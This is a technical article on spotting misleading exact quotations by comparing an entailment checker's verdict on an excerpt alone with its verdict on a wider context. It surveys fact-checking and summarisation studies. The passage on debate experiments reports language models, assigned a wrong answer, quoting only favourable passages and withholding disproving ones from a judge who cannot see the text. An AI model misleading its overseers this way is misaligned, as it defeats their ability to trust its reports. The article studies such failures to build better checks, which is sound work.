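# Detecting misleading excerpts by expanding context and comparing entailment

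## When does an accurate excerpt mislead?

A passage is quoted out of context when removing it from its surroundings changes what it appears to mean, even if every word is accurate. Advertisements for the 1995 thriller *Se7en* credited the critic Owen Gleiberman with the phrase "a small masterpiece", but he had written those words about the opening credits and gave the film a B−. Advertisers do this on purpose, but software that answers questions by collecting passages from documents can do it by accident. A program that only compares the copied words with the original will not detect the change in meaning.

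In an invented example, a report on a clinical trial contains the sentence "Patients given the drug recovered four days sooner." The next sentence says that the difference vanished once the researchers matched the groups for age. Someone copies the first sentence word for word as evidence that the drug speeds recovery. Those patients did recover sooner, but presumably they were also younger and would have recovered sooner without the drug.

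### Source, excerpt, claim and verdict

The *source* is the complete document, here the trial report. An *excerpt* is a passage that someone copies word for word from the source and offers as evidence. The *claim* is the statement the excerpt is meant to support, here "the drug speeds recovery".

*Entailment* is the relation between a text and a claim when a careful reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true. This is looser than proof in logic, because the reader brings ordinary knowledge to the text. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, a study of how language models cite their sources, gave human annotators a handy test for it. A source *s* supports a claim *c* if one can truthfully say "According to *s*, *c*". (A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write and assess text, such as the ones behind chatbots.)

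A *verdict* is the decision of a checker, either a person or a program, that a text supports a claim, contradicts it, or leaves it unsettled. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives its judging models similar definitions. The first two verdicts require evidence that "consistently" supports or refutes the claim, and the third covers evidence that is off the subject or too thin. Some systems add a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) does this, but counts that verdict as "not enough information" on datasets that allow only three.

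A *misleading excerpt* is one that supports the claim when read alone, although the source as a whole does not. Whether an excerpt misleads depends on the claim. If the claim were only that the treated patients recovered sooner than the others, the sentence from the trial report would be fair evidence. The source does not have to contradict the claim. One reader might take the age-matched result as a sign that the drug has no effect, and another might find the trial inconclusive, but neither would say that the report supports the claim. An excerpt can also mislead when the claim is true. If a larger trial later showed that the drug works, the excerpt would still misrepresent this report.

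### How a checker comes to see only the excerpt

Anyone holding the trial report would read the next sentence. The trouble starts when the work passes through several hands.

Suppose a hospital asks an automated system whether to adopt the drug. The system might be a pipeline, a chain of programs that each do part of the job. The first program splits the question into parts: does the drug speed recovery, what are its side effects, and what does it cost? For each part, a second program searches a collection of documents and selects promising passages. A third writes a claim and attaches the passage as evidence. A fourth, the checker, judges the claim using only that passage. Its verdict is an *excerpt-only verdict*, because it doesn't have the rest of the report, which the second program did. The last program composes an answer from the approved claims alone, without even the passages.

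*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a current system with a checker of this kind. Every proposed claim comes with a locator, the address of its evidence in the original, and the system fetches the content at that address itself. It mechanically compares exact claims, such as a household budget's savings goal of $20,000, with that content. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call "that sees only the claim and the cited content".

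The designers isolated the checker to reduce bias from the reasoning of the program that proposed the claim, which is a sensible concern. But this isolation removes the rest of the source along with the proposer's argument, and only the argument could bias the checker. A designer could withhold the argument and still supply more of the document. As things stand, the result depends heavily on how much text the locator covers. If it points to a paragraph of the trial report, the checker also sees the sentence about age, but if it covers only the sentence saying that patients recovered four days sooner, the checker will reasonably approve the claim.

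### What a verbatim check proves

Many systems include a safeguard on quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge who cannot read a text can still find the right answer by listening to language models that can. The texts were science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the *debate* version, two models argued for opposite answers to a question about the story. In the *consultancy* version, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Because the judge never saw the story, the models could have made up passages without a safeguard.

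To prevent this, a program checked each quotation. It converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed punctuation, and searched the story for the quotation as one unbroken string. It marked the quotation as verified if it found a match and unverified if it didn't. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

A match proves only that the excerpt's words occur in the source in that order. This is still useful. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left the judge with only the arguments, accuracy fell because models defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. But a matching excerpt may begin just after "It is not true that". Once punctuation is removed, "The ship was empty?" and "The ship was empty." become the same string, and a character's lie inside quotation marks looks the same as the narrator's own statement.

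Human judges in the same study chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements (22% of consultancies and 12% of debates). In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Often such a consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but when the consultant gave none, it was very hard to know whether none existed or the consultant was withholding it. String matching cannot detect such omissions because it checks only the quoted text.

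Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a similar tool to check whether a passage is in the article. They describe the usual setting, in which the judge can see only short verified quotations, as an artificial limit.

Newer systems match quotations more strictly and also check their context. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires each quotation to occur as one contiguous span in the passage it cites and to have at least two words and eight characters. The program allows for differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks, and drops any quotation that fails. A separate auditing model must then confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Code enforces this requirement, and no model can waive it, but the code can't ensure that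 the auditor interpreted the context well.

A quotation can also fail a string match for innocent reasons. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that a string match succeeded for 90.12% of 5,427,588 database records about plants and animals, each with a supporting quotation. Some of the rest failed because the extracting model had taken its evidence from a different field of the database, or because the stored text encoded quotation marks in a way that broke the comparison. The study uses a separate test for whether a quotation supports the recorded value.

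### What can still go wrong when every word is right

Worledge and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on the errors that remain when text is copied exactly. They compared answers ranging from word-for-word quotation to free rewording, using 480 questions that included web searches and requests for medical advice. For the quoted answers, the language model GPT-4 had to use exact quotations from the sources it received, joined by as few of its own words as possible. Annotators measured citation precision by judging whether each cited source supported at least one claim in the sentence that cited it. The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds: a claim taken out of context, a source that only shared keywords with the sentence, and a source that was relevant but less specific than the sentence.

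For quoted answers, every failure was of the first kind. The table gives the paper's figures for four types of answer, with the counts in the last column calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Kind of answer | Failures among sampled citations | Failures out of context |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted word for word | 3 of 1,383 | 3 (100%) |
| Reworded and condensed from quotations | 23 of 998 | 1 (4.3%) |
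| GPT-4, with citations found afterwards | 34 of 193 | 5 (14.7%) |
| Google Gemini | 28 of 244 | 1 (3.6%) |

The 100% is based on three cases, so it is some evidence about the kind of error but very little about its frequency. Quoting word for word does not seem to make an answer more likely to take claims out of context, since GPT-4 with citations found afterwards did so more often, in 5 of 193 citations. Exact quotation eliminated the other two faults but not this one.

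The rate of three in 1,383 may also understate the problem. The quotations came from snippets of about 1,000 characters, and if annotators read no further than the snippet, they would have missed anything elsewhere in the source that changed a quotation's meaning. GPT-4 also had no incentive to mislead anyone. How often deployed assistants distort their sources would have to be measured separately.

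In one of the three cases, a user typed "right to property according to the constitution of india is a", and the system answered with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The quotation was exact, but the source was an exam question that listed this sentence among several statements and asked the student which were correct. The sentence is true, because a 1978 amendment removed property from India's list of fundamental rights. But nothing on the page indicated this, so the citation fails the "According to *s*, *c*" test. A false statement quoted from another exam question would have looked just as convincing.

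### Five causes

Extracts can go wrong in other ways too, some of them slightly outside this subject. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 programs had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from 100 news articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. The programs are now old, so the rate is mainly of historical interest, but the types of problem have not changed. The most common, found in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear referent. In another 10.7%, a linking word such as "but" appeared without one of the statements it should connect. False connections were rarer. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", though the climbers had died trying to climb Mount Everest. Copying the first three sentences of the article caused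 the fewest problems of any method, which makes sense because those sentences stay together and no earlier text is missing.

A broken reference mostly confuses the reader, and it can be repaired. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from fact-checking articles, rewrites each copied sentence to make its pronouns and other references explicit. The result is no longer a word-for-word copy, so a plain string match may reject it. This repair does not fix the drug trial example, because naming the drug makes the sentence clear but no less misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that in 4.9% of the summaries, the references and links were sound but the selection still gave a wrong impression.

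For a single excerpt and a single claim, the causes of a wrong impression sort into five.

**The excerpt omits the speaker.** Suppose a newspaper reports, "The manufacturer says the battery lasts ten years." An excerpt that reads only "the battery lasts ten years" makes the newspaper appear to vouch for the battery. If a claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses a second model call to check that the evidence establishes who spoke, what they said and when. This guards against false attribution, but it would miss the battery excerpt because the reporting verb appears only in the source.

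**The words fall under a negation, a condition or a question.** "If the valve fails, the tank will overflow" yields the alarming excerpt "the tank will overflow". The exam question is another example, and it shows that the governing words can be in a different sentence. A heading such as "Common myths" can reverse the meaning of everything below it on the page. Words that signal these contexts are called *cues*, and there are enough of them to need separate treatment.

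**The excerpt omits a nearby qualifier.** A *qualifier* is a statement in the source that limits, conditions or withdraws what the excerpt seems to say. The sentence about age in the trial report is an example. In a real case, *Evidence of clinical efficacy of homeopathy* (Cucherat, Haugh and Gooch, 2000) begins its conclusion with "There is some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". After a semicolon, it adds that the strength of this evidence is low because the trials were of poor quality, and that the better trials were more likely to be negative. The British Homeopathic Association quoted the opening clause to a House of Commons inquiry without the rest.

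**The qualifier is far from the excerpt.** If the sentence about age were in an appendix forty pages later instead of on the next line of the trial report, the excerpt, the claim and the right verdict would stay the same, but a checker who read the surrounding paragraph would find nothing wrong. Historians face this problem with letters. Lerone Bennett Jr. cited one in which Abraham Lincoln explained that he did not openly oppose the anti-immigrant Know-Nothing Party because its members were "mostly my old political and personal friends". In the rest of the letter, Lincoln described his break with those friends and foresaw the "painful necessity" of taking an open stand against them.

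**The excerpt reports only one side of mixed evidence.** A review might cover ten trials, of which four found faster recovery and six found no difference. An excerpt describing one of the four is accurate, and no sentence in the review withdraws or limits it, but the reader can't tell from it that most of the trials found no difference. The instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* list two situations of this sort separately from plain support and refutation. In one, the evidence both supports and refutes the same part of the claim. In the other, the claim is literally true but selectively omits context.

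This last cause is the hardest to define, because every excerpt leaves something out. If nine of the ten trials had found faster recovery, quoting one of the nine would be fair, even though the tenth had not. Only four did, so quoting one of them is not fair. For splits between these two, careful readers of the same review will disagree about whether it supports the claim, and so about whether the excerpt misleads.

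## How does comparing a narrow and a wide context reveal a misleading excerpt?

A misleading excerpt stops supporting the claim once a checker reads enough of the source. This suggests running the checker on the excerpt alone, then again with some of the surrounding text, to see whether the verdict changes.

### Two runs of the same checker

The checker can be a language model or a smaller model trained for *natural language inference* (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Here the premise is the excerpt or the window and the hypothesis is the claim, so the three labels match the three verdicts. If a language model outputs only words, one can run the same prompt twenty times and use the share of each verdict as its rough probability.

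The comparison then goes as follows.

1. Give the checker the claim and the excerpt, and record $s_0$, the probability of support.
2. Find the excerpt in the source and add the $k$ sentences before it and the $k$ sentences after it.
3. Give the checker the same claim with this window, and record $s_k$, the probability of support, and $c_k$, the probability of contradiction.
4. Calculate the drop in support, $d_k = s_0 - s_k$.
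5. If the excerpt-only verdict was "supports", flag the excerpt when $d_k \geq \tau$ or $c_k \geq \gamma$.

The designer chooses the thresholds $\tau$ and $\gamma$ by testing them on excerpts that people have labelled as fair or misleading. Lower thresholds catch more misleading excerpts but also flag more fair ones.

In this version of the drug trial example, $\tau = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The claim is that the drug speeds recovery, and the sentence about age comes directly after the excerpt. Three sentences after that, the researchers write, "The drug did not shorten recovery in this trial." The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

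| Sentences added on each side | Support | Settles nothing | Contradiction | Drop | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.85 | Yes |

Adding one sentence shows that age may explain the difference, so the report no longer settles whether the drug works. Adding five also brings in the researchers' conclusion, which contradicts the claim. If both of those sentences were in an appendix instead, support would stay at around 0.90 and the rule would not flag the excerpt, because an unchanged verdict reflects only the text inside the window.

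The two conditions in the rule often overlap. The three probabilities add up to 1, so if $c_k$ is at least 0.5, $s_k$ is at most 0.5. If support from the excerpt alone was 0.92, it has then dropped by at least 0.42, which is enough for a flag anyway. The contradiction condition matters when the excerpt supported the claim only weakly. For example, if support falls from 0.55 to 0.35 while contradiction reaches 0.55, the drop is only 0.20, but the source still contradicts the claim.

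The expanded verdict is enough to decide whether to accept the claim, but the excerpt-only run helps explain a rejection. A low $s_k$ could mean that someone attached an irrelevant passage, which is a harmless mistake, or that the passage seems to support the claim only when read out of context. A system might respond to an irrelevant passage by searching again, and to a misleading one by rechecking everything else from the same origin.

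### What each change of verdict means

| Excerpt only | With the window | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Contradicts | The excerpt misleads |
| Supports | Settles nothing | The excerpt lost a qualifier or a speaker, or the longer text confused the checker |
| Supports | Supports | The window contains no problem that the checker can detect |
| Settles nothing | Supports | The excerpt is incomplete |
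| Settles nothing | Contradicts | The excerpt is weak evidence, and the source is against the claim |
| Contradicts | Supports | The excerpt misleads in the other direction, for example by quoting an objection that the source goes on to answer |

If an excerpt supports a claim on its own but the wider context contradicts the claim, that is strong evidence that the excerpt is misleading. Something in the wider context must appear to conflict with the claim, and ordinary filler is unlikely to make a checker report a contradiction.

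A change from support to "settles nothing" is harder to interpret. It is the right result for the sentence about age, and for the exam option that a system in the study by Worledge and colleagues quoted as a fact. But a checker that handles long texts badly will produce the same change for a fair excerpt. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, tested whether NLI models can tell if a document supports the sentences of its summary. When they used whole documents as premises, most sentences that human annotators had judged faithful got a support score close to zero. The model was trained on premises of a few dozen tokens, but these documents were often thousands of tokens long. The method also split each document into chunks and averaged their scores, so each chunk unrelated to the sentence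 lowered the average. A detector that used this checker for its expanded verdicts would flag most fair excerpts.

Two tests that take little compute can help find what caused a drop in support. The first is to pad the excerpt with unrelated text of the same length as the window. If support falls just as far, the length caused the drop. The second is to remove the added sentences one at a time. If support returns when the sentence about age is removed, that sentence is probably the qualifier, and the system can show it to a person.

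A checker can also make the opposite error and keep returning "supports" when it should withdraw that verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* reports that language models acting as judges under-use the verdicts that take neither side, even when their instructions allow them. The sentence about age may not be enough to change such a judge's verdict. One prompt in that study has the judge break the claim into parts and assess the evidence for each, with a "mixed" option for conflicting or selective evidence. A detector could ask for the expanded verdict in this form, so that the judge can record a qualifier without withdrawing support for the whole claim.

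A verdict can also stay the same because it never depended on the text. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested this by replacing the relevant evidence for 300 claims with items written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) still reached a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Of these, 33 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the same model's verdicts with the proper evidence. Presumably the models already knew something about the claims or guessed from their wording. In a comparison of two contexts, such a model would support the claim both times and miss the misleading excerpt. This affected only 7% to 14% of claims, and a third run with no relevant text would identify many of them. If the model supports the claim even in that run, its unchanged verdict is little evidence that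 the excerpt is fair.

Support that appears only in the wider context usually means that the excerpt was too short. "He served as its CEO from 2006 to 2010" supports a claim about John Smith only if the excerpt includes the previous sentence, which names him. *AtomCite* (2026), a system that checks citations to particular pages of long documents, handles a similar case by returning "verified-nearby" when the claim is supported by a page within two pages of the cited one instead. AtomCite can use these neighbouring pages to repair a citation, but only the cited page counts as evidence for the verdict, so a qualifier on the next page cannot overturn a citation that the system has approved.

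### How much text to add

A window with a fixed number of sentences is the easiest to build, but it doesn't account for how the document is organised. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give an example from their program Claimify, which extracts checkable claims from chatbot answers. An item in a bulleted list might read "Investing in renewable energy sources." The sentence above the list would show whether this is a recommendation or something a company has done, but if the list is long, a narrow window leaves that sentence out. Claimify lets users set the number of sentences before and after the passage separately, and can also add the headings above it. When checking for misleading excerpts, including headings would add very little text, and a heading such as "Common myths" can reverse the meaning of a passage several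 paragraphs below it.

Even a wide window may be too small. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini estimated that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combined facts from more than one sentence of the document. In at least half of those cases, the source sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window. In government reports and chemistry papers, they were usually spread over fifteen sentences or more. These figures show that related statements in long documents are often far apart, although they measure the spread of facts combined in a summary, not the distance between an excerpt and its qualifier.

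Another option is to use the section or block of text that contains the excerpt. *VeriTrail* (2025), a system that traces unsupported statements through several stages of text generation, first selects individual sentences as evidence. When those sentences come from the original source, it gives the judge the whole block around them, because a sentence may be ambiguous alone. If the blocks together exceed the size limit, VeriTrail selects again from the evidence it has already chosen, until what remains fits or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Repeated selection could remove a qualifier if the selecting model tends to choose text that bears directly on the claim.

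Whole sections follow the author's divisions and keep a list with its introduction. But their lengths vary, and length affects the checker, so a single value of $\tau$ may not suit both a two-line section and a ten-page one. The kinds of window also differ in how much computation they need, which matters when a system checks thousands of excerpts.

### Growing the text one sentence at a time

The window can also grow until it meets a stopping rule for how much context is enough. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini built INFUSE, which works this way, to check summaries. The hypothesis is a sentence from the summary, and the premise comes from the document.

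INFUSE first scores each document sentence $d$ against the summary sentence $h$ by adding the probability that $d$ entails $h$ to the probability that $h$ entails $d$. The second probability helps when a document sentence supports only part of a longer summary sentence. For example, "He resigned from his post in order to make this appearance" does not establish that a police chief resigned to appear on the BBC's *Question Time*, but the longer statement nearly entails the shorter one. INFUSE then ranks the document's sentences by their combined scores.

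INFUSE adds sentences to the premise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the NLI model again after each addition. Let $u_i$ be the probability of "neutral" after $i$ sentences. As long as $u_i$ falls, the premise is becoming more informative about the summary sentence, for or against it. When $u_i \geq u_{i-1}$, INFUSE stops, discards the last addition, and returns the support score for the previous premise. The premises averaged about two to five sentences, depending on the dataset.

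The researchers compared this with several other ways to choose a premise. They measured each method by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen faithful summary a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over seven groups of summaries, which ranged from short news items to scientific papers.

| Premise | Average AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole document, with scores averaged over chunks | 58.74 |
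| A fixed number of sentences, chosen by an earlier method called SENTLI | 62.56 |
| The single best sentence | 63.78 |
| A fixed number of sentences, chosen by INFUSE's ranking | 65.01 |
| A growing number of sentences (INFUSE) | 65.84 |

Choosing relevant sentences accounts for most of the improvement over using the whole document. The stopping rule adds less than one point over taking a fixed number of sentences from the same ranking, but it means the designer doesn't have to find the best number. The improvement also depends on the documents. On scientific papers of about 4,400 tokens, INFUSE scored 71.38 and the whole-document method 62.78, but on short news articles the two were almost level, at 73.42 and 72.77.

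These results support using small, relevant premises to check whether a document supports a sentence. They don't apply to misleading excerpts, because INFUSE selects the sentences most likely to support the hypothesis. Suppose it checks the claim that the drug speeds recovery. The top-ranked sentence is "Patients given the drug recovered four days sooner", which gives a neutral probability of, say, 0.10. Adding the next sentence, "Treated patients also left hospital earlier", lowers it to 0.07. A third sentence, about the size of the dose, raises it to 0.11, so INFUSE stops with a high support score. It never reaches the sentence about age, which ranks far down the list because it does not entail the claim.

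INFUSE's stopping rule treats support and contradiction alike, because the neutral probability falls when the evidence moves towards either. The problem comes from the ranking, which determines which sentences are considered before the search stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that INFUSE can stop at a local minimum, where one unhelpful sentence ends the search although a later one would have helped. They suggest continuing until the neutral probability rises by a large margin. This would lengthen the premise, but a qualifier near the bottom of the ranking would still be added late or not at all. SENTLI is more likely to include a qualifier because it selects the sentences with the highest contradiction scores as well as those with the highest support scores, although its average in the table is lower.

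A rule that stops expanding the window once the checker is confident of support would miss misleading excerpts, because they make the checker confident at $k = 0$, before the window has grown. The window should instead grow outwards from the excerpt in document order, and stop only when the checker reports a contradiction or the window reaches a length limit. A checker that runs at ten window sizes has ten chances to produce a large drop in support by accident, so the threshold has to be higher than for one run.

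The INFUSE experiments also show a bias that could hide a real drop in support. When the researchers lengthened the premise from one ranked sentence to ten, the average support score for *unfaithful* summary sentences rose, even though each added sentence ranked lower than the last. INFUSE also gave scores near 1 to some unfaithful sentences that differed from the document in only a few words. Claims often repeat the excerpt's words, which stay in the window as it grows. An NLI model that relies on shared words may therefore still score a claim as supported after the wider context adds a "not".

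### Keeping unrelated conflicts out of the verdict

A long text may conflict with a claim on a point that nobody asked about. Suppose the claim is "In a trial of 400 patients, the drug speeded recovery", and a longer report of a well-run trial supports the part about recovery but gives the number of patients as 412. A strict checker given the patient table will report a contradiction. The claim's number is wrong and worth correcting, but an excerpt from this report about recovery is not misleading.

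Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, address this by giving the checker a question along with the two texts. Their simplest example has the premise "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis "Jack is sleeping in the park." These ordinarily contradict each other, but for the question "Where is Jack?" the right label is entailment, because both sentences place him in the park. The problem is worse in whole documents, because under the usual definition one small conflict rules out entailment, no matter how much of the text agrees.

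The researchers converted four existing datasets to this form, producing 21,655 examples. One dataset pairs Wikipedia biographies with biographies written by language models. Both biographies of Lanny Flaherty describe him as an American actor, but one gives his birth year as 1942 and the other as 1949, so the label depends on whether the question is about his profession or his birth. Five models from OpenAI and Google, all from 2024 or earlier, judged the examples with and without the question. The table shows their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing gives 50%) when the prompt included a few solved examples.

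| Texts compared | With the question (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of images | 69.2 | 54.6 |
| Passages for and against a proposition | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| Evidence and a model's answer based on it | 72.6 | 67.8 |
| Two biographies of one person | 79.8 | 59.5 |

The gain is largest for the biographies partly because each pair has 28 questions on average, often with different labels, and a model that isn't given the question cannot get them all right. A claim about one fact already makes clear what matters, so the gain for misleading excerpts would probably be nearer to the five points in the third row, where the model's answer had been written for the question. Some labels were also wrong. People who checked small samples agreed with 76% to 94% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

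For the drug trial, the detector could use the user's original question, "Does the drug speed recovery?", in both runs. This is safer than using a question made from the excerpt, which covers only what the excerpt already mentions and so is likely to make the missing context irrelevant. For example, if the question were "How soon did the treated patients recover?", the sentence about age would be irrelevant, and the checker would have good reason to ignore it.

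Canby and colleagues also tested an indirect comparison, in which a model answers the question from each document separately and another call compares the two answers without seeing the documents or the question. A detector could do the same with the excerpt and the window. The excerpt alone would give "yes, by four days", and the window would give "not once age is taken into account". On all four datasets, the indirect method did worse on average than direct comparison with solved examples. Two correct answers can differ, as when one document yields "the only girl in the class" and the other "Charlotte". The indirect method came closest to direct comparison on the passages for and against a proposition, where every question had a yes-or-no answer. A claim is also most naturally put as a yes-or-no question.

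### Restoring context to the claim

A claim, like an excerpt, can lose its context. Suppose a chatbot writes that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations." A checker finds that Smith opposes regulating artificial intelligence and rejects the claim, although the original sentence was correct. The missing words belong in the claim, so adding more text around the evidence would not help.

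Metropolitansky and Larson, who give this example, propose a similar test that compares a narrow and a wide version of the claim itself. The narrow version, $C$, is the claim as extracted. A language model writes the wide version, $C_{\max}$, by adding as much of the missing context as possible. The system searches for evidence for each version separately and checks whether that evidence supports it. If the evidence for $C$ supports $C$, the system also checks whether it supports $C_{\max}$. The table lists the seven possible outcomes, with the results for claims that Claimify extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers and checked through Google Search.

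| Outcome | Share of claims (%) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ already had all its context | 16.3 | Yes |
| Both versions have support, and the evidence for $C$ also supports $C_{\max}$ | 47.6 | Yes |
| Both versions have support, but the evidence for $C$ does not support $C_{\max}$ | 7.9 | Only if the reasons don't matter |
| Only $C$ finds support in its own evidence, and that evidence also supports $C_{\max}$ | 5.8 | Yes |
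| Only $C$ finds support in its own evidence, and that evidence does not support $C_{\max}$ | 6.5 | No |
| Only $C_{\max}$ has support | 5.0 | No |
| Neither version has support | 10.8 | Yes |

The third row covers verdicts that are correct for the wrong reasons. A page about a building architect named John Miller could support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect," even though the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

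The fifth row is the nearest equivalent to a drop in support. Its share was between 6.5% and 8.2% across four extraction programs and two search engines. These figures do not estimate how often excerpts mislead, because searches for the two versions of a claim usually return different evidence and because a more detailed claim is harder to support. A test for misleading excerpts has to use the same claim in both runs. Otherwise, a change of verdict could come from either the source or the new wording. If a claim is missing context, a system should restore that context before comparing the excerpt with the window.

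*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaves the wording of a claim unchanged and supplies its context separately. The claims come from medical answers written by language models. In the claim-only mode, a verifying model sees a single claim. In the full-context mode, it also sees the user's question and the complete answer, with instructions to use them only to interpret the claim, not as evidence that it is true. In both modes, the model judges the claim from its own medical knowledge, without a source.

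The study scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they identified false claims, combining recall and precision. It tested both small separate claims and groups of related clauses, such as a diagnosis and the findings behind it. The ranges cover three subsets of the 276 answers.

| Verifying model | Unit | Claim only | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Separate claims | 0.30–0.36 | 0.48–0.49 |
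| GPT-5.4 | Grouped clauses | 0.41–0.45 | 0.48–0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Separate claims | 0.33–0.38 | 0.22–0.34 |
| GPT-4o | Grouped clauses | 0.35–0.42 | 0.14–0.30 |

GPT-5.4 did better with the full answer, particularly on separate claims, which had lost the most. GPT-4o, an older model, mostly did worse. It may have treated a confident answer as evidence despite the instructions, though this can't be determined from the scores alone. Adding more source text carries a similar risk. That text is evidence, but the checker still has to work out how each sentence bears on the claim. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether wider context makes the verdict itself more accurate.

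### Tests of the comparison itself

No published study seems to have measured how well a change of verdict detects misleading excerpts, so its recall and false-alarm rate are unknown. The thresholds in the worked example also have no experimental basis.

The closest match is a step in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors in reports written by groups of cooperating language models. The step checks whether the complete source document supports the whole of each passage that a model extracts. If not, it labels the passage "snippet missing context". This produces one verdict instead of comparing two, but the difference is small for a word-for-word excerpt. The excerpt is also the claim being checked, and any text supports a claim that repeats it, so $s_0$ is close to 1 without a test. A low score against the full source therefore means a large drop.

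This version would catch the exam option, which the exam page doesn't present as true, but would miss the drug trial. The report supports the excerpt's own words in that case, so a detector for that kind of excerpt has to test the claim.

In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) use another kind of comparison to find headline quotations that change what the speaker meant. Their model represents the meaning of each quotation as a list of numbers, then uses these lists to compare the headline's quotation with those in the article. A quotation is distorted if none in the article has the same meaning. This comparison would not expose a misleading excerpt copied word for word, because the excerpt always matches the passage it came from.

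A direct test of the comparison would need fair and misleading excerpts with their complete sources, and the same claims in both runs. It should also measure how well $s_k$ does alone. If a low $s_k$ identifies misleading excerpts as reliably as a large drop does, the excerpt-only run is unnecessary. The drop is most likely to do better when the test set also contains irrelevant passages, which have a low $s_k$ but don't support the claim even on their own.

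## Does a wider context make the verdict more accurate?

A drop in support after expanding the context is evidence of a misleading excerpt only if the verdict with the wider context is more accurate. If the checker handles single sentences well but long passages badly, the drop mostly reflects the checker's errors.

### Evidence that depends on its surroundings

An older experiment, in *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021), comes closest to a direct test. Its system checks scientific claims against the abstracts of research papers. It labels each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it, or giving too little information, and marks the sentences that justify the verdict. The paper compares three versions. The full-abstract model processes the whole abstract and predicts the verdict and the sentences together. The pipeline extracts sentences first, then passes only those to a second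 model, which predicts the verdict. The hybrid is trained on full abstracts but receives only extracted sentences at test time.

An annotator went through 128 pairs of claims and abstracts from SciFact, a biomedical dataset. The evidence sentences were enough to justify the verdict in 82 pairs, but the other 46 also needed the rest of the abstract. One claim in those 46 pairs was that errors in giving drugs through a vein are most common with bolus doses (a whole dose given at once). The evidence sentence, "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses", doesn't specify which errors, but the start of the abstract explains that the study was about intravenous drugs.

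The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of definite verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of pairs that received the right definite verdict.

| Version | Evidence sufficient alone | Evidence needs the abstract | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-abstract model | 84.5 | 72.7 | 14.0% |
| Pipeline | 90.7 | 70.0 | 22.8% |
| Hybrid | 68.7 | 23.1 | 66.4% |

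The hybrid's recall fell to 13% on the 46 pairs, or six pairs, and all six verdicts were right. For most of the others, it answered that there was not enough information. That is correct for someone who sees only "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses", but the answer key was based on the whole abstract, so the low recall makes the hybrid look worse than it was. The hybrid was also generally too cautious, reaching the right definite verdict on only 45 of the 82 pairs with sufficient evidence. Presumably the short inputs were unlike anything in its training.

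The pipeline learned to give verdicts on too little evidence. Its second model trained on extracted sentences, but the training labels came from people who had read the abstract, so training rewarded a definite answer even when the sentence did not justify it. If the annotated sample is typical, this happened in about a third of the examples. A checker trained this way is a poor choice for the excerpt-only run because it will report support where a careful reader would find the excerpt unclear.

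The advantage of the full abstract is smaller than it looks in percentages. The precision and recall figures imply that the full-abstract model and the pipeline each got 28 of the 46 context-dependent pairs right. The full-abstract model gave three wrong definite verdicts and the pipeline gave six, a difference of three verdicts in a single training run. On the 82 pairs where the evidence was sufficient alone, the pipeline did better, with 73 right against 68.

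These excerpts were also incomplete rather than misleading. The experiment shows that surrounding text can affect a verdict, but it doesn't test whether a model will withdraw a verdict of support when the wider context calls for it.

### When the abstract is too narrow

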